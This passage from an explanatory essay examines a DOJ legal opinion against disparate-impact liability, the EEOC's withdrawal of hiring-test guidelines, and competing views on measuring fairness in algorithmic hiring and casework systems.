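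The Office of Legal Counsel answers the complaint about evidence by citing *Ricci*. New Haven discarded the exam even though, the Court found, it did not have strong grounds to expect that it would lose a disparate-impact case. The office takes this as proof that fear of liability can lead an employer to discriminate even when the law does not require it to. The case shows that this can happen, but we can't tell from one city's decision how often it does. Employers also know from *Ricci* that they can be liable for overreacting.

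The opinion does not bind courts, and Kim and Johnson point out that such opinions deserve no special weight outside the executive branch. SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* quotes an employment lawyer who says that the opinion changes neither the statute nor the regulations, and that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims. Still, Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) tells employers to expect legal challenges that use the opinion's arguments, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reads the opinion as a call for the Supreme Court to update *Griggs*.

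### The withdrawal of the federal guidelines

Federal agencies had begun abandoning disparate-impact liability before the opinion. After a 2025 executive order, the Justice Department and the EEOC stopped using it in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democratic president, has criticised the commission's enforcement plan. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that she pointed to the growing use of AI tools in employment decisions and the biases these tools can contain.

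The opinion attacks two sets of EEOC guidelines. The commission has already rescinded one of them, the 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective 6 July 2026. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves against a discrimination claim by showing they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

The other set is the 1978 guidelines on employee selection, which contain the four-fifths rule. The opinion objects mainly to their requirements for validation studies. It counts 34 items that the guidelines call essential for a study comparing test scores with job performance, and it argues that such burdens push employers to avoid liability by considering race. The complaint about complexity seems reasonable, but a simpler study of the same kind would still be one of the best ways to find out whether hiring software identifies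 good workers.

The EEOC has split the withdrawal of these guidelines into two proposals, one covering their interpretation of the law and the other their record-keeping rules. The law firm Seyfarth lists both among ten rulemaking plans that the commission announced around the start of July. The National Law Review reports that the commission expected to finish the proposal on legal interpretation in November 2026 and put it into effect in January 2027. Law360 reports that the proposed withdrawal has gone to the White House for review, and by early December there was no sign that the commission had completed it.

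On 24 June, two weeks after the opinion, a White House office extended its approval of the record-keeping rules until June 2029. The renewal process began under the Biden administration, according to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026). The association advises federal contractors to keep asking applicants for their race and sex.

If the EEOC withdrew the guidelines, that would not automatically end other agencies' use of them. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the federal government, has removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, citing the opinion. New York City's bias audits would continue because a city law requires them.

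Private employers must now decide whether to keep testing their hiring software. A test that finds a gap could become evidence against them, and a correction that takes race into account could lead to a claim of disparate treatment. An employer that stops testing could still lose a private lawsuit over a gap it never looked for. Bloomberg Government cautions that the opinion is not permission to stop monitoring.

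### What the three positions disagree about

Suppose a city's caseworkers needlessly investigate 16% of honest women and 10% of honest men. Using a corrected model, the city would needlessly investigate 12% of the women and 10% of the men. Kleinberg and his co-authors would have reason to prefer the model because it makes fewer mistakes and has a smaller gap between women and men. Balayn and Gürses would ask whether the city should be investigating these people at all, and who decided that it should. If the Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning applied here, the question would be whether the engineers had adjusted the model to change the results for one sex.

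Part of this disagreement is over whether to compare AI with human decisions or with an ideal. The city can find out whether the AI system or the caseworkers make more mistakes by giving both the same applications. Researchers could also study whether the label "debiased" encourages agencies to adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected, as EDRi's foreword to *Beyond Debiasing* suggests it may. But no measurement can determine whether improving on the caseworkers makes a system good enough.

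The positions also differ on whether a group difference in the records is simply a fact or the result of unfair treatment. This is partly an empirical question. An independent reassessment can show whether the insurance company's managers rated women too harshly. Historians and economists can sometimes trace a real difference in experience or education to past discrimination, though this is harder.

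Even people who agree on all the causes of a disparity could disagree about who should remedy it. Suppose everyone accepts that women applying to a company have less experience in claims handling because other firms refused to hire them. The Office of Legal Counsel holds that a business should not have to answer for disparities it did not create. *Beyond Debiasing* treats such inequalities as central, because a system that ignores them can make them worse. Kleinberg and his co-authors would separate the part of the disparity that other firms caused from the part that the company's own choices caused, but that would not settle whether the company owes these women anything.

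The remaining dispute is over who chooses the measure of fairness. The Office of Legal Counsel gives employers wide freedom to define their business goals, and would limit how far unequal results can override those goals. Balayn and Gürses want less discretion for providers and more influence for the people whom a system affects. Kleinberg and his co-authors see an advantage in algorithms because they make the choice visible, so a court or regulator can examine it. Researchers can calculate how many people each measure would help or harm, but this does not show whose errors matter most or who has the right to decide.

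Whether disparate-impact liability pushes employers to hire by race is also an empirical question, although both sides of the legal argument treat it mostly as a matter of principle. Researchers could compare employers' hiring before and after the federal agencies dropped the doctrine in 2025, but private lawsuits have continued, so any change might be small and hard to interpret. One obvious source of data would be the workforce reports that the EEOC proposes to end.
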